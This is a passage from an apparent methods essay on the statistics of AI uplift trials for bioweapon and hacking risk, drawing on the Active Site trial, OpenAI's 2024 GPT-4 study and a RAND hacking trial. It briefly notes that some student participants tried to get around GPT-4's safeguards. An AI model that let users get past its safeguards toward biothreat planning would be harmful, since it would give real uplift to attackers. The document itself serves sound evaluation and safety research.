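The uncertainty in the trial supports Anthropic's caution. The trial reported scores of 63% ± 13% for Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% for the control group. If ±13% is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two scores runs from 1.7 to 3.7. If it is a 95% margin of error, the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include the threshold of 2.8, so a rule that compared only the estimate with the threshold would have cleared Opus 4 on insufficient evidence. For Sonnet 4,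 the upper limit is about 2.6 on the first reading and 3.0 on the second, so the trial alone may not have excluded 2.8 for that model either.

The upper threshold had a different problem. The trial could not have reached a ratio of 5, however capable the model was, so in effect it could only help to rule danger out. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative threshold, but if this means the gain in score, the largest possible gain was 0.75.

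*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state which results would rule a capability in or out. Anthropic did so, although stating a threshold is not enough if the trial's design makes it impossible to reach. Few developers had run trials to which this recommendation would apply. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, but it omits OpenAI's 2024 study.

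### Getting more from the same data

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI and has more power to do so than a two-sided test. This is reasonable, since few people need proof that AI hinders novices. But it makes the cell culture result, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059, look stronger than it would in a conventional two-sided test, where the p-value would be roughly 0.1. A one-sided test is also still a test of whether uplift is greater than zero, so failing to find a benefit does not prove that uplift is below a safe margin.

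The Bayesian model that pools the five tasks gives an interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the core sequence, which implies a probability of roughly 7% that AI at least doubled completion. That figure is more useful to a decision-maker than "not significant", provided that results on the other tasks are a guide to the whole sequence. The team chose the model from four candidates by how well each predicted held-back results. This helps rule out a model that fits badly, but it doesn't show that pooling the tasks was justified.

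Hong and colleagues conclude from the pooled results that the average uplift on a single task is probably modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6 times. A modest limit on each task doesn't by itself guarantee a modest limit on a sequence of tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by their central estimate of 1.42 at each of three successive steps, it would multiply the chance of finishing all three by 2.9. The model's estimate for the sequence is much lower, at 1.32, because it allows for personal ability. People who pass one task are likely to pass the next with or without AI.

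Counting intermediate steps reduces the floor effect, since many more people start a task than finish it. This analysis gave decent evidence that AI helped people get further. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible but untested, because the trial ended after eight weeks. Researchers running a later trial could register the furthest step reached as the main outcome and follow participants for longer.

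### Should researchers correct for multiple tests?

If AI has no effect and researchers run ten independent tests at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests must be significant at the 0.5% level. This stricter threshold reduces power. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 50% at the 0.5% level.

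This correction became the main point of dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study of attack plans. The company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, as Gizmodo reported. Biologists gained an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, which was not significant after the correction. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected mainly that the correction had changed what counted as significant.

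Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He said OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once on a combined score. He read OpenAI's footnote as implying that this test would have given a significant result. He also pointed out that 9 of the 10 comparisons favoured GPT-4 and that each condition had only 25 people.

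Marcus is right that OpenAI could have used a single test. Averaging each person's scores over the five stages of the plan and comparing the averages would have used all the data and needed no correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when the scores come from the same people and tend to rise and fall together.

He overstates the evidence in some of his other arguments. He compared the biologists' gains on all five stages to five coin tosses landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance, but the scores came from the same people, so they are not independent. He also noted that, on one stage, four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 passed OpenAI's cut-off of eight points, against one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of the five who passed in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time.

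A significant result would not have settled the safety question either. If a gain of 0.88 points only just reached significance at the 5% level, its 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 1.76. OpenAI's claim of "at most" mild uplift would then depend on whether 1.76 points on a ten-point scale is mild, and the study had not defined "mild" in advance.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, made no correction across their four secondary outcomes, arguing that each measured a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive could reach about 19%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections and publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values, so that a correction can't hide a real risk.

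The right correction for multiple tests also depends on how the developer will use the results. If any one positive result triggers stricter safeguards, ten uncorrected tests will often trigger them needlessly. If the developer has to show that uplift is below the margin on all ten tasks before it relaxes safeguards, no correction is necessary, because a dangerous model would have to pass by luck on the task where it is dangerous.

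### Description or larger trials?

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. Under the heading "Description over power", they ask for a detailed record of how participants use AI and where they go wrong, rather than for statistical power. In early sessions, for example, the model told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Ten people are enough to discover a problem like this, which a p-value would not reveal.

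They also argue that regulators and developers don't currently need a single go or no-go answer. Anthropic's decision about which safeguards to apply to Claude Opus 4, made several months before they published, is a counterexample. A description of how people used the model could have informed that decision, but without a comparison group it couldn't have shown how much better those users did than people with only the internet.

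Their suggested sample size shows why the number of participants still matters. They propose that the number of people in the AI arm be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm would have 100 people, which they consider a reasonable start for detecting successful uplift that happens 1% of the time. But 100 people have only a 63% chance of including even one such case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people. They accept that larger studies are more powerful, other things being equal.

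In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior authors, proposes running more large trials, about one every six months. He thinks the Active Site trial was valuable even without a significant result, because it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk and established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. It would also help researchers interpret a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than finding money.

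Researchers can use both approaches, and one of the Los Alamos recommendations would also help larger trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the Active Site trial, nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. Letting everyone attempt each segment would produce more data on the later tasks, though researchers would still have to measure how many people could complete the whole procedure unaided.

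## Does the average hide the people whom AI helps most?

A trial with a million participants would measure the average effect of AI almost exactly, but it would not show how many people AI had helped. Researchers see how each person does with AI or without it, but not both, so they can't tell whether someone who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it. Having each person try both conditions doesn't fully solve this, because the second attempt either repeats a task the person has already tried or involves a different task.

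Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website that tests a new design and finds the same click rate, 50%, with both versions. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned half the users into clickers and the other half into non-clickers. He proves that, outside a few special cases, even infinite data can't reveal what share of people a change has harmed. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) makes the same point about the share who benefit, and adds that people commonly misunderstand it.

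### Bounds on the share helped

The data do limit the possibilities. For a pass-or-fail task, let a be the share of people who succeed either way, h the share who succeed only with AI (the helped) and d the share who succeed only without it (the harmed). The success rates in the two arms are then

p1 = a + h

p0 = a + d

and subtracting gives p1 − p0 = h − d. The average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed, and many pairs of numbers have the same difference.

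Since d can't be negative, h must be at least p1 − p0. Everyone helped succeeds with AI, so h can't exceed p1. Everyone helped also fails without AI, so h can't exceed 1 − p0. Together,

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ h ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

and the success rates alone can't narrow this range any further.

In the Active Site trial, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture. If we take these rates as exact, AI helped between 13.6% and 44.7% of participants.

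| Type | Fewest people helped | Most people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 55.3% | 24.1% |
| Succeeds only with AI | 13.6% | 44.7% |
| Succeeds only without AI | 0% | 31.2% |
| Fails either way | 31.2% | 0% |

Both columns fit the results exactly. The rates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +28.1 points, so the lower bound on the share helped could be zero. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) develops margins of error for such bounds, so that researchers can tell whether a wide range comes from having too few participants or from being unable to observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment.

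AI could plausibly have harmed some participants, since a model can mislead people, as happened in molecular cloning. But it is hard to believe that it harmed 31% of them, because they also had the whole internet and could have ignored the model. Luck also affects who succeeds. Suppose AI has no effect and everyone has a 60% chance of success on each run, independently of their other runs. Then 24% of people would succeed in the run with AI and fail in the run without it, and another 24% would do the reverse. So a large share of people can count as "helped" without AI having transformed their abilities.

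If researchers assume that AI never harms anyone, they can set d to zero, and the share helped then equals the average effect. A clearly worse result in the AI arm would refute this assumption, but no trial result can confirm it.

### What narrows the bounds

Traits measured before assignment can narrow the bounds. Kallus calculates the bounds separately for each group of people with the same traits, then averages them. Suppose half the participants are good at reasoning, and AI raises their success rate from 80% to 90%, while the rate for the other half rises from 30% to 48%. The overall rates are 55% and 69%, close to those in cell culture. Based on those rates alone, AI could have helped up to 45% of people. But it can have helped at most 20% of the first half, because only 20% of them fail without AI. The limit for the second half is 48%, and averaging the two lowers the overall limit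 to 34%.

Splitting participants by a trait can also raise the lower bound on the share of people AI helped. If AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in one half of the participants and lowers it by 10 in the other, the average effect is zero, but AI must have helped at least 5% of all participants and harmed at least 5%.

In one special case of Kallus's proof, nobody can do the task without AI, so AI can't reduce anyone's chance of success, and the share helped equals the success rate in the AI arm. Very hard tasks in hazard trials come close to this. In Active Site's core laboratory sequence, 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without, so the share helped must lie between zero and 5.2%, a far narrower range than for cell culture.

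### Could a few newly capable people matter?

Suppose those completion rates held exactly for 1,000 similar novices, so that 52 would finish with AI and 66 without it. If the 52 are all among the 66, AI enables nobody who couldn't finish without it. If the two groups don't overlap, 118 people could finish either with AI or without it, nearly twice the 66 who could finish without it, even though the average effect is slightly negative.

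This matters only if people can find the route that works for them. If all 1,000 relied on AI, the gains and losses would cancel and only 52 would finish. A trial assigns each person to one route, but a persistent attacker could try both. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) studies the medical version of this problem. It calculates an upper limit on how much patients would gain if each received whichever treatment suited them better, using only the averages and variances that a trial reports.

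The more familiar worry is that the people who benefit have some dangerous trait in common. If AI does nothing for novices and adds 20 percentage points for skilled people, the average effect in a trial with 90 novices and ten skilled people is only 2 points. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a reply to the Active Site trial on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts matters more than uplift for novices and will come first.

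An average could conceal a few people who gained a lot from AI, but such a group is speculation until a trial finds it. If merely supposing that it exists were enough to dismiss a null result, no null result could ever count against the claim that AI is dangerous. This is a good reason not to treat the hidden group as a finding, but it isn't evidence that AI affects everyone equally.

Everyone whom AI enabled to finish would count as a success in the AI arm, and the upper 95% limit on that arm's completion rate is 12.6%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI did not newly enable a fifth of these novices, however unevenly its effects fell. It neither supports nor excludes the possibility that AI enabled one in thirty. Anyone who proposes that AI helps a hidden group more has to name a trait its members share, so that researchers can measure it and test for a larger effect among people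 who have it.

### Active Site's subgroup tests

Hong and colleagues ran tests of this kind for nonverbal reasoning, prior biology experience and prior experience with language models. They used only the cell culture results, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They had specified all three tests before learning who was in which arm, and none was significant.

The tests estimate a ratio of odds ratios, which is the factor by which AI's odds ratio is multiplied for each extra standard deviation of the trait. A value of 1 means the trait makes no difference to AI's effect. In cell culture, AI's overall odds ratio was about 1.8. If we treat that as the effect for a participant with an average score, we can work out which effects on other participants are consistent with the data.

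| Trait | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | p-value | AI's odds ratio, low scorers | AI's odds ratio, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 | 1.3 to 5.3 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| Experience with language models | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 | 1.5 to 6.4 | 0.5 to 2.1 |

("Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.)

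The data on biology experience are compatible with AI multiplying the odds of success by five for people with little experience and cutting them by 40% for people with more. They are also compatible with a somewhat larger benefit for the more experienced. Hong and colleagues report that they "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects", which is accurate but does not show that the effects were similar.

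Even the high scorers were novices, with about 9 points out of 30 on the biology scale, so these tests provide no evidence about professional virologists.

A fourth test, of how often people searched YouTube, was also not significant. It is harder to interpret because the searches happened after assignment, so heavy searchers in one arm may differ from those in the other.

The reasoning results also show how easy it is to misread separate tests. Each extra standard deviation of reasoning multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the control arm (p = 0.02) and by 1.84 in the AI arm (p = 0.075). These effects are almost the same, and the direct test of the difference between them gave the p-value of 0.90 in the table. But because only the control arm's result was significant, the separate p-values could be misread as showing that AI makes reasoning ability unnecessary.

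### Why subgroup tests need so many people

Suppose N people split equally between two arms, and results within each arm have a standard deviation of σ. The estimated average effect has a variance of

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

If half the participants are skilled and half are unskilled, the estimated effect in each group is based on half the sample and has a variance of 8σ²/N. The difference between the two effects, called the interaction, therefore has a variance of 16σ²/N, four times that of the average effect.

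As a result, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. If AI adds 20 points on average, an interaction that large would mean a gain of 30 points for one group and 10 for the other. An interaction half as large, with gains of 25 and 15 points, takes sixteen times as many people, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Active Site planned for about 150 participants to detect an average gain of 21.6 points. It would have needed about 600 to detect an interaction of that size, and about 2,400 to detect one half as large.

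Researchers who run the test anyway will usually miss the interaction. If a trial has 80% power for the average effect, it has about 29% power for an interaction of the same size and 11% for an interaction half that size. In the second case, a significant result in the right direction would overstate the interaction by a factor of at least 2.8, because no smaller estimate would reach significance. A striking subgroup finding from a trial of 100 or 150 people therefore deserves suspicion, and more so the more subgroups the researchers examined.

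### Modification depends on the scale

The choice of measure, which can reverse who appears to gain most, can also decide whether skill modifies the effect of AI at all. Here are two invented trials:

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, untrained | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Trial A, trained | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | 3.5 |
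| Trial B, untrained | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Trial B, trained | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 | 1.6 |

In trial A, the risk ratio is the same for trained and untrained people, but AI raises the trained group's success rate by six times as many percentage points. In trial B, AI raises both groups' success rates by the same number of percentage points, but the risk ratio is larger for untrained people. If two groups start from different success rates and AI has any effect, at least one of these measures will differ between them.

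Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect differed between people, measuring the effect as an odds ratio. Even if the odds ratio were exactly 1.8 for everyone, the gains in percentage points would still differ. An odds ratio of 1.8 raises a 10% chance of success to 17% and a 50% chance to 64%, so the second person gains about twice as much as the first. To estimate how many more people could complete a dangerous task, we need the gain in percentage points (the risk difference), and a non-significant interaction on the odds scale doesn't show whether that gain varies with skill.

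### Do novices or experts gain more?

Two published trials randomised people at more than one skill level, and the more skilled group gained more from AI in only one of them. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), GPT-4 raised the accuracy of attack plans by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students. In the hacking trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, AI raised completion of the easiest series of challenges by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants.

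The two groups in the OpenAI study used different versions of GPT-4. The biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. A second method, which also picked up technical errors, found a smaller gap, with 28 cases among students and 17 among biologists. The biologists' larger gain could therefore reflect the model and not their expertise. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

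Chance could also explain the gap. The two gains differ by 0.63. If each gain has a standard error of about 0.45, which would put the biologists' result at the edge of significance, the difference has a standard error of 0.64.

RAND describes its evidence of greater uplift among novices as "limited". If the two tiers were equal in size and about half the participants finished the easiest series, the 13-point gap between the tiers' gains would have a standard error of roughly 16 points. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these speedups were not significant either. Almost nobody finished the harder series with or without AI, so the trial can't show who gains more on the tasks that matter most.

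Newer models have also made this comparison out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total. If an agent does nearly all the work, novices and technical users could end up with similar success rates, and novices would then gain more percentage points only because they started lower.

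In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, the experts all worked without AI, so the study gives no estimate of how much AI would have helped them. No public wet-lab trial seems to have randomly assigned experts to work with or without AI, so the claim that experts would gain the most in the laboratory still rests on plausibility.

Skill is never randomly assigned in these comparisons, and biologists differ from students in age, patience and familiarity with chatbots as well as in expertise. About half of the students in OpenAI's trial used language models every day, while very few of the biologists did. A larger effect among biologists would show that AI helps people like them more, but not that their expertise was the reason.

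### Designing a trial for the upper tail

If the concern is a small number of very capable people, the simplest step is to choose an outcome that counts them. Suppose ten people in each arm of an invented trial write plans, and specialists mark them out of ten:

- Control arm: 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8
- AI arm: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10

Both arms average 5, but three people in the AI arm scored 8 or more, against one in the control arm. The average hides this difference. A trial can still estimate the net change in how many people reach any given mark, because scoring at least 8 is a pass-or-fail outcome. A completion rate like Active Site's already counts only the people who finished the task.

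OpenAI's cut-off of 8 points for its attack plans was an outcome of this kind, and OpenAI also tried other cut-offs. At 7 and 8, more biologists passed with GPT-4, and the effect on the total number of passes was moderately large but not significant. At 9 and 10, too few people passed on most tasks for the comparison to be informative.

Quantile effects don't require a cut-off. For example, researchers can compare the 90th percentile score in the AI arm with the 90th percentile score in the control arm. The difference describes how the two distributions differ but not how much any individual gained, because the people who score near the top with AI may not be the ones who would have done so without it.

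The NeuroGrid hacking contest shows how easily teams that score well can be confused with teams that were already skilled. Help Net Security reports that the AI teams' advantage narrowed "as skill level increased", to 1.69 times among the top 5%. If the organisers ranked teams by their contest results, as they probably did, the top 5% are the teams that did best, not those known beforehand to be skilled. Even in a randomised contest, that figure would describe the upper tail of results rather than the effect of AI on skilled teams.

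Estimating effects at quantiles far from the middle also requires larger trials. If scores follow a bell curve, estimating the effect at the 90th percentile as precisely as the average effect takes about three times as many people, and at the 99th percentile about 14 times as many. With 25 people per arm, as in each of OpenAI's groups, the estimate at the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on one person's score.

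A more efficient approach is to recruit more of the people who are likely to be in the tail. If 10% of participants are skilled, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about 11 times the sample that the average effect requires. If half are skilled, it takes only four times. Researchers can afterwards weight the two groups' results back to the original mix. (Applying that average to real attackers requires further assumptions.)

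Before the trial starts, researchers should choose the skill groups, the test that sorts people into them and the scale for comparing results. They should then randomise within each group. They also need tasks on which each group has room to improve. Using tasks that range from easy to very hard makes it more likely that each group will have at least one task that can show a gain.

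## What can spoil the comparison after randomisation?

Random assignment makes the two arms comparable at the start. Afterwards, participants may leave, get access to AI that the rules forbid, pass tips to one another or abandon one task for another. If these things happen differently in the two arms, the difference in results may reflect them as well as the effect of AI. Recruiting more people reduces chance imbalance but not this bias.

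### Dropout

In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues analysed the results both with and without them. Their main analysis, by intention to treat, included everyone in their randomly assigned arm and counted people who left without completing a task as having failed it. The per-protocol analysis included only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or completed all five tasks early. An independent committee applied this rule without knowing who was in which arm.

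The choice did not affect the main outcome, because all nine people who finished the core sequence met the rule. For cell culture, it changed whether the result was statistically significant at the conventional threshold.

| Cell culture | AI arm | Control arm | Gap | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| People who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
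| People who did not | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | | |

The second p-value is more impressive, but randomisation no longer protects the comparison behind it. Only access to AI was assigned at random, and that access may have influenced who kept attending.

Suppose AI has no effect on whether anyone can do a task, and 50 of the 100 people in each arm can do it. In the control arm, 20 of the 50 who can't do it give up and leave. In the AI arm, everyone stays because the model keeps offering suggestions. The success rate among everyone randomised is 50% in both arms. Among those who stayed, it is 50% with AI and 62.5% without, so analysing only them makes AI look harmful when it had no effect on success.

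The Active Site trial kept almost the same share of people in each arm, 83% with AI and 84% without. That is reassuring, but the people who remained could still differ between the arms, for example if the AI arm lost its weakest members and the control arm lost its most impatient. The attendance rule is also flawed because it let people qualify by completing all five tasks, so success helped determine who entered the analysis. Very few people can have qualified that way, since only nine completed even the three core tasks.

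Much of the increase in the gap arises because the rule removed mostly failures from both arms. It removed 11 failures and two successes from the AI arm, and 10 failures and two successes from the control arm. If 50 of 100 people succeed in one arm and 40 of 100 in the other, removing 20 failures from each widens the gap from 10 points to 12.5, even though the AI has helped no one more than before.

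The two analyses are also meant to estimate different effects. Intention to treat estimates how much access to AI changes the share of people who succeed, including people who might quit. If AI makes novices less likely to give up, that is part of the danger, and a per-protocol analysis can miss it. But a determined attacker may never quit, so the effect among persistent people is also worth estimating. Estimating it from only the participants who happened to persist requires a further assumption.

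### Lee's bounds

The economist David Lee devised a method that makes the assumption explicit. It estimates a range for the effect of AI on people who would have stayed in the trial whichever arm they were assigned to.

In the Active Site trial, the control arm kept a slightly larger share of people (84.2% against 83.1%). Assume that AI never kept anyone in the trial who would otherwise have left. Everyone who stayed in the AI arm would then have stayed in the control arm too. But the 64 people who stayed in the control arm include a few who would have left if they had been given AI. Their share is

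(84.2 − 83.1) / 84.2 = 1.3%

or about 0.83 of a person. Nobody knows whether these extra people succeeded or failed, so the method removes them both ways:

- If they all succeeded, the control rate falls to (40 − 0.83) / (64 − 0.83) = 62.0%, and the gap is 79.7 − 62.0 = 17.7 points.
- If they all failed, the control rate rises to 40 / (64 − 0.83) = 63.3%, and the gap is 16.4 points.

The effect on people who would have stayed whichever arm they were assigned to is therefore between about 16 and 18 points, before allowing for sampling error. Sampling error adds far more uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the per-protocol gap runs from 1.5 to 31.8 points.

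The range is so narrow because it assumes monotonicity, meaning that AI affects attendance in only one direction. That is hard to believe over eight weeks, since one person may leave because the model's advice keeps failing and another may stay because the model is always there to ask. Without monotonicity, the share of people who would have stayed whichever arm they were in could be as low as 83.1 + 84.2 − 100 = 67%, and the effect on them could be anywhere from −3 to +45 points. Similar dropout rates make Lee's range narrow even if the assumption is false.

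Cell culture is an easy case, because the researchers know whether each person completed it before the trial ended. If specialists mark written plans at the end of a trial, a person who leaves has no mark, and even an intention-to-treat analysis has to assume something about the missing mark. A similar problem affects the finding that Active Site's AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For that analysis, Hong and colleagues assumed that people who left would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who remained. This is doubtful, since few of the people who failed the attendance rule had succeeded. The comparison of success rates doesn't need this assumption.

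The best remedy for dropout is to lose fewer people. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends tracking dropout by arm during the trial, setting limits in advance that trigger a review or a pause, and interviewing people who leave.

### When the control arm uses AI

People in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger concern with language models, because anyone can open one. This contamination of the control arm usually makes AI look less useful than it is.

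Suppose everyone in the AI arm uses AI, 30% of the control arm uses it secretly, and the AI arm succeeds 10 percentage points more often. The secret users have a counterpart in the AI arm, namely the 30% who would have used AI in either arm. Assignment made no difference to these people. The whole 10-point gap therefore comes from the other 70%, who use AI only if the researchers assign it to them. Statisticians call them compliers. In general,

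effect on compliers = effect of assignment / (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

which here gives 10 / (1 − 0.3) = 14.3 points. The first section's example of an AI arm in which only half used the model is the same calculation, with the non-use in the other arm.

The formula depends on several assumptions besides random assignment. Assignment must affect results only through AI use, which would be false if people in the control arm lost heart on learning that they had no AI. There must be nobody who would use AI only if forbidden to, and one person's assignment must not affect another's results. "Use" must also mean the same thing in both arms. If the secret users had only a weak public chatbot that gave half the benefit, the true effect of full access would be 10 / (1 − 0.15) = 11.8 points rather than 14.3. Even when all the assumptions hold, the answer applies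 only to compliers, who may gain more or less from AI than people who cheat.

Active Site had little contamination to correct. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, two had used it once, two had used it in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer. In the AI arm, two of the 77 left within 48 hours without opening a model. Counting the four control participants who reported using AI as full users, and the two who left the AI arm as non-users, raises the cell culture gap from 13.6 points to 13.6 / (0.974 − 0.053) = 14.7 points. If all seven who gave no answer had also used AI, the gap would be 16.4 points.

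Such a correction can't make a null result statistically significant, because it widens the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate. With four users, the interval for cell culture goes from (−1.8, 28.1) to about (−2.0, 30.5) and still includes zero. If 30% of a control arm uses AI, the observed effect shrinks to 70% of its size, and the trial needs about twice as many participants to recover the lost precision.

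Hong and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the four control participants who admitted using AI, and reached the same conclusions. This check is harmless with only four people, but in a trial with heavy contamination it would introduce a new bias. Researchers can remove control participants who used AI, but they can't identify the people in the AI arm who would have done the same if assigned to the control arm. Suppose 40 of 100 control participants would succeed without AI, and ten of those who would fail use it. Removing those ten raises the control arm's success rate from 40% to 44%, even if AI is useless.

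For that reason, monitoring the control arm and removing violators, which interviewees suggested to Paskov and colleagues, is a weaker remedy than it sounds. Interviewees also suggested a better one, an "amnesty" after the study so that people can admit to using AI without a penalty. Their answers supply the number that the complier formula needs. Active Site relied mainly on prevention. Participants worked on laptops and phones that the study provided, with AI sites blocked on both the device and the network, and the rules forbade studying at home. Preventing cheating is harder in remote trials. It also conflicts with realism, since a large prize for success would imitate an attacker's motivation but give control participants more reason to cheat.

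### What counts as "without AI"?

Active Site blocked the AI summaries that ordinary search engines now display, so the trial's control arm was cleaner than a real novice's internet.

In an invented example, 10% of people succeed using an internet without AI, 14% using ordinary search with its AI summaries, and 20% using ordinary search plus a leading model. The leading model's effect is 10 percentage points compared with the internet without AI and 6 compared with ordinary search. Both figures are correct. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the 6-point figure, because people will have ordinary search in any case. The 10-point figure is the one for a government asking how much AI in general has increased the danger.

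Problems arise when researchers update the comparison without saying so. One interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point conceal a large total change. Suppose three successive models raise the success rate from 10% to 14%, 18% and then 22%. If the control arm in each trial uses the previous model, researchers will measure an uplift of only 4 percentage points each time, although the total rise is 12. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control condition, which identifies the effect within one trial, from a baseline that researchers hold fixed to compare trials over time.

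A control condition can also exclude help other than AI. Active Site barred both arms from emailing, messaging and posting questions on forums. The rule applied to everyone, so it does not bias the comparison, but it does change the estimand. If a model mostly replaces the advice of a knowledgeable friend, it will add more for people who can't contact one.

Some people will not join a trial that might deny them AI. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and METR lost programmers from its follow-up study for this reason. Refusing beforehand does not bias the comparison among people who do join, although those who join may rely on AI less and gain less from it. Leaving after an unwelcome assignment is worse because it affects one arm more than the other. Active Site's retention was almost equal across arms, so there is no sign that control participants left in protest. *Principles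 and Guidelines* suggests offering the control arm AI access after the study. This may make the control condition easier to accept, and it doesn't affect the results if measurement has finished.

### When one task opens the next

In the Active Site trial, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. A higher success rate with AI on a task like this may only mean that more people reached it, which is one reason Hong and colleagues warn against causal claims about single tasks.

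Looking only at people who passed cell culture can bias the estimate of AI's effect on virus production. Of these people, 14 of 53 succeeded at virus production with AI (26%) and 9 of 42 without it (21%). If AI helped people pass cell culture, the 53 may include weaker participants who would not have passed without it.

Suppose that without AI, 50 of 100 people pass the first task, and 20 of those 50 pass the second. With AI, 20 weaker people also pass the first task, and one of them passes the second. AI has no effect on anyone's performance on the second task, but the success rate among people who reach it is 40% without AI (20 of 50) and 30% with it (21 of 70). AI appears to make people worse at the second task because it helped weaker people pass the first.

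Failing the first task removes people from the later comparison just as dropping out does, so Lee's method applies. If AI never stopped anyone from passing cell culture, about 10 of the 53 people who passed in the AI arm did so only because of it. Removing 10 who succeeded at virus production puts AI's effect on that task at −13 points among people who would have reached it anyway, and removing 10 who failed puts it at +11. The data therefore don't show whether AI helped with virus production itself, even before accounting for sampling error.

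Letting participants choose which tasks to work on can also distort the comparison. If AI makes cell culture more rewarding, people may spend more hours on it and fewer on molecular cloning. Their cloning results could then get worse even if AI made each hour of cloning more productive. A head start on one task can also carry over to another. The median time to succeed at micropipetting was about two days with AI and three without. Participants could not start cell culture until they had reached at least a halfway standard in micropipetting or until day ten. Part of the AI arm's six-day advantage in cell culture may therefore come from starting earlier.

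None of this affects the comparison of everyone randomised. To isolate the effect on one task, researchers can fix the hours for each task and give everyone working materials at the start of each stage, whether or not they succeeded at the last one. The second measure extends the segments that Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed. It makes the trial somewhat less realistic, because an attacker who fails at one stage does not receive working materials for the next.

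### When the AI changes during the trial

Participants in the Active Site trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 study days and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. They could use models from three companies. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text by volume, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%.

The new models did not bias the comparison, because the whole AI arm got each one at the same time and the control arm worked over the same weeks. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the more serious problem arises when participants use materially different versions of a supposedly single treatment. Suppose a trial recruits people in two equal waves, and an update between them raises a model's effect from 5 points to 20. The overall estimate would be 12.5 points, which is not the effect of either version. If a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm is in the second wave, any other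 difference between the waves, such as a repaired instrument, will also distort the result unless the researchers compare people within each wave.

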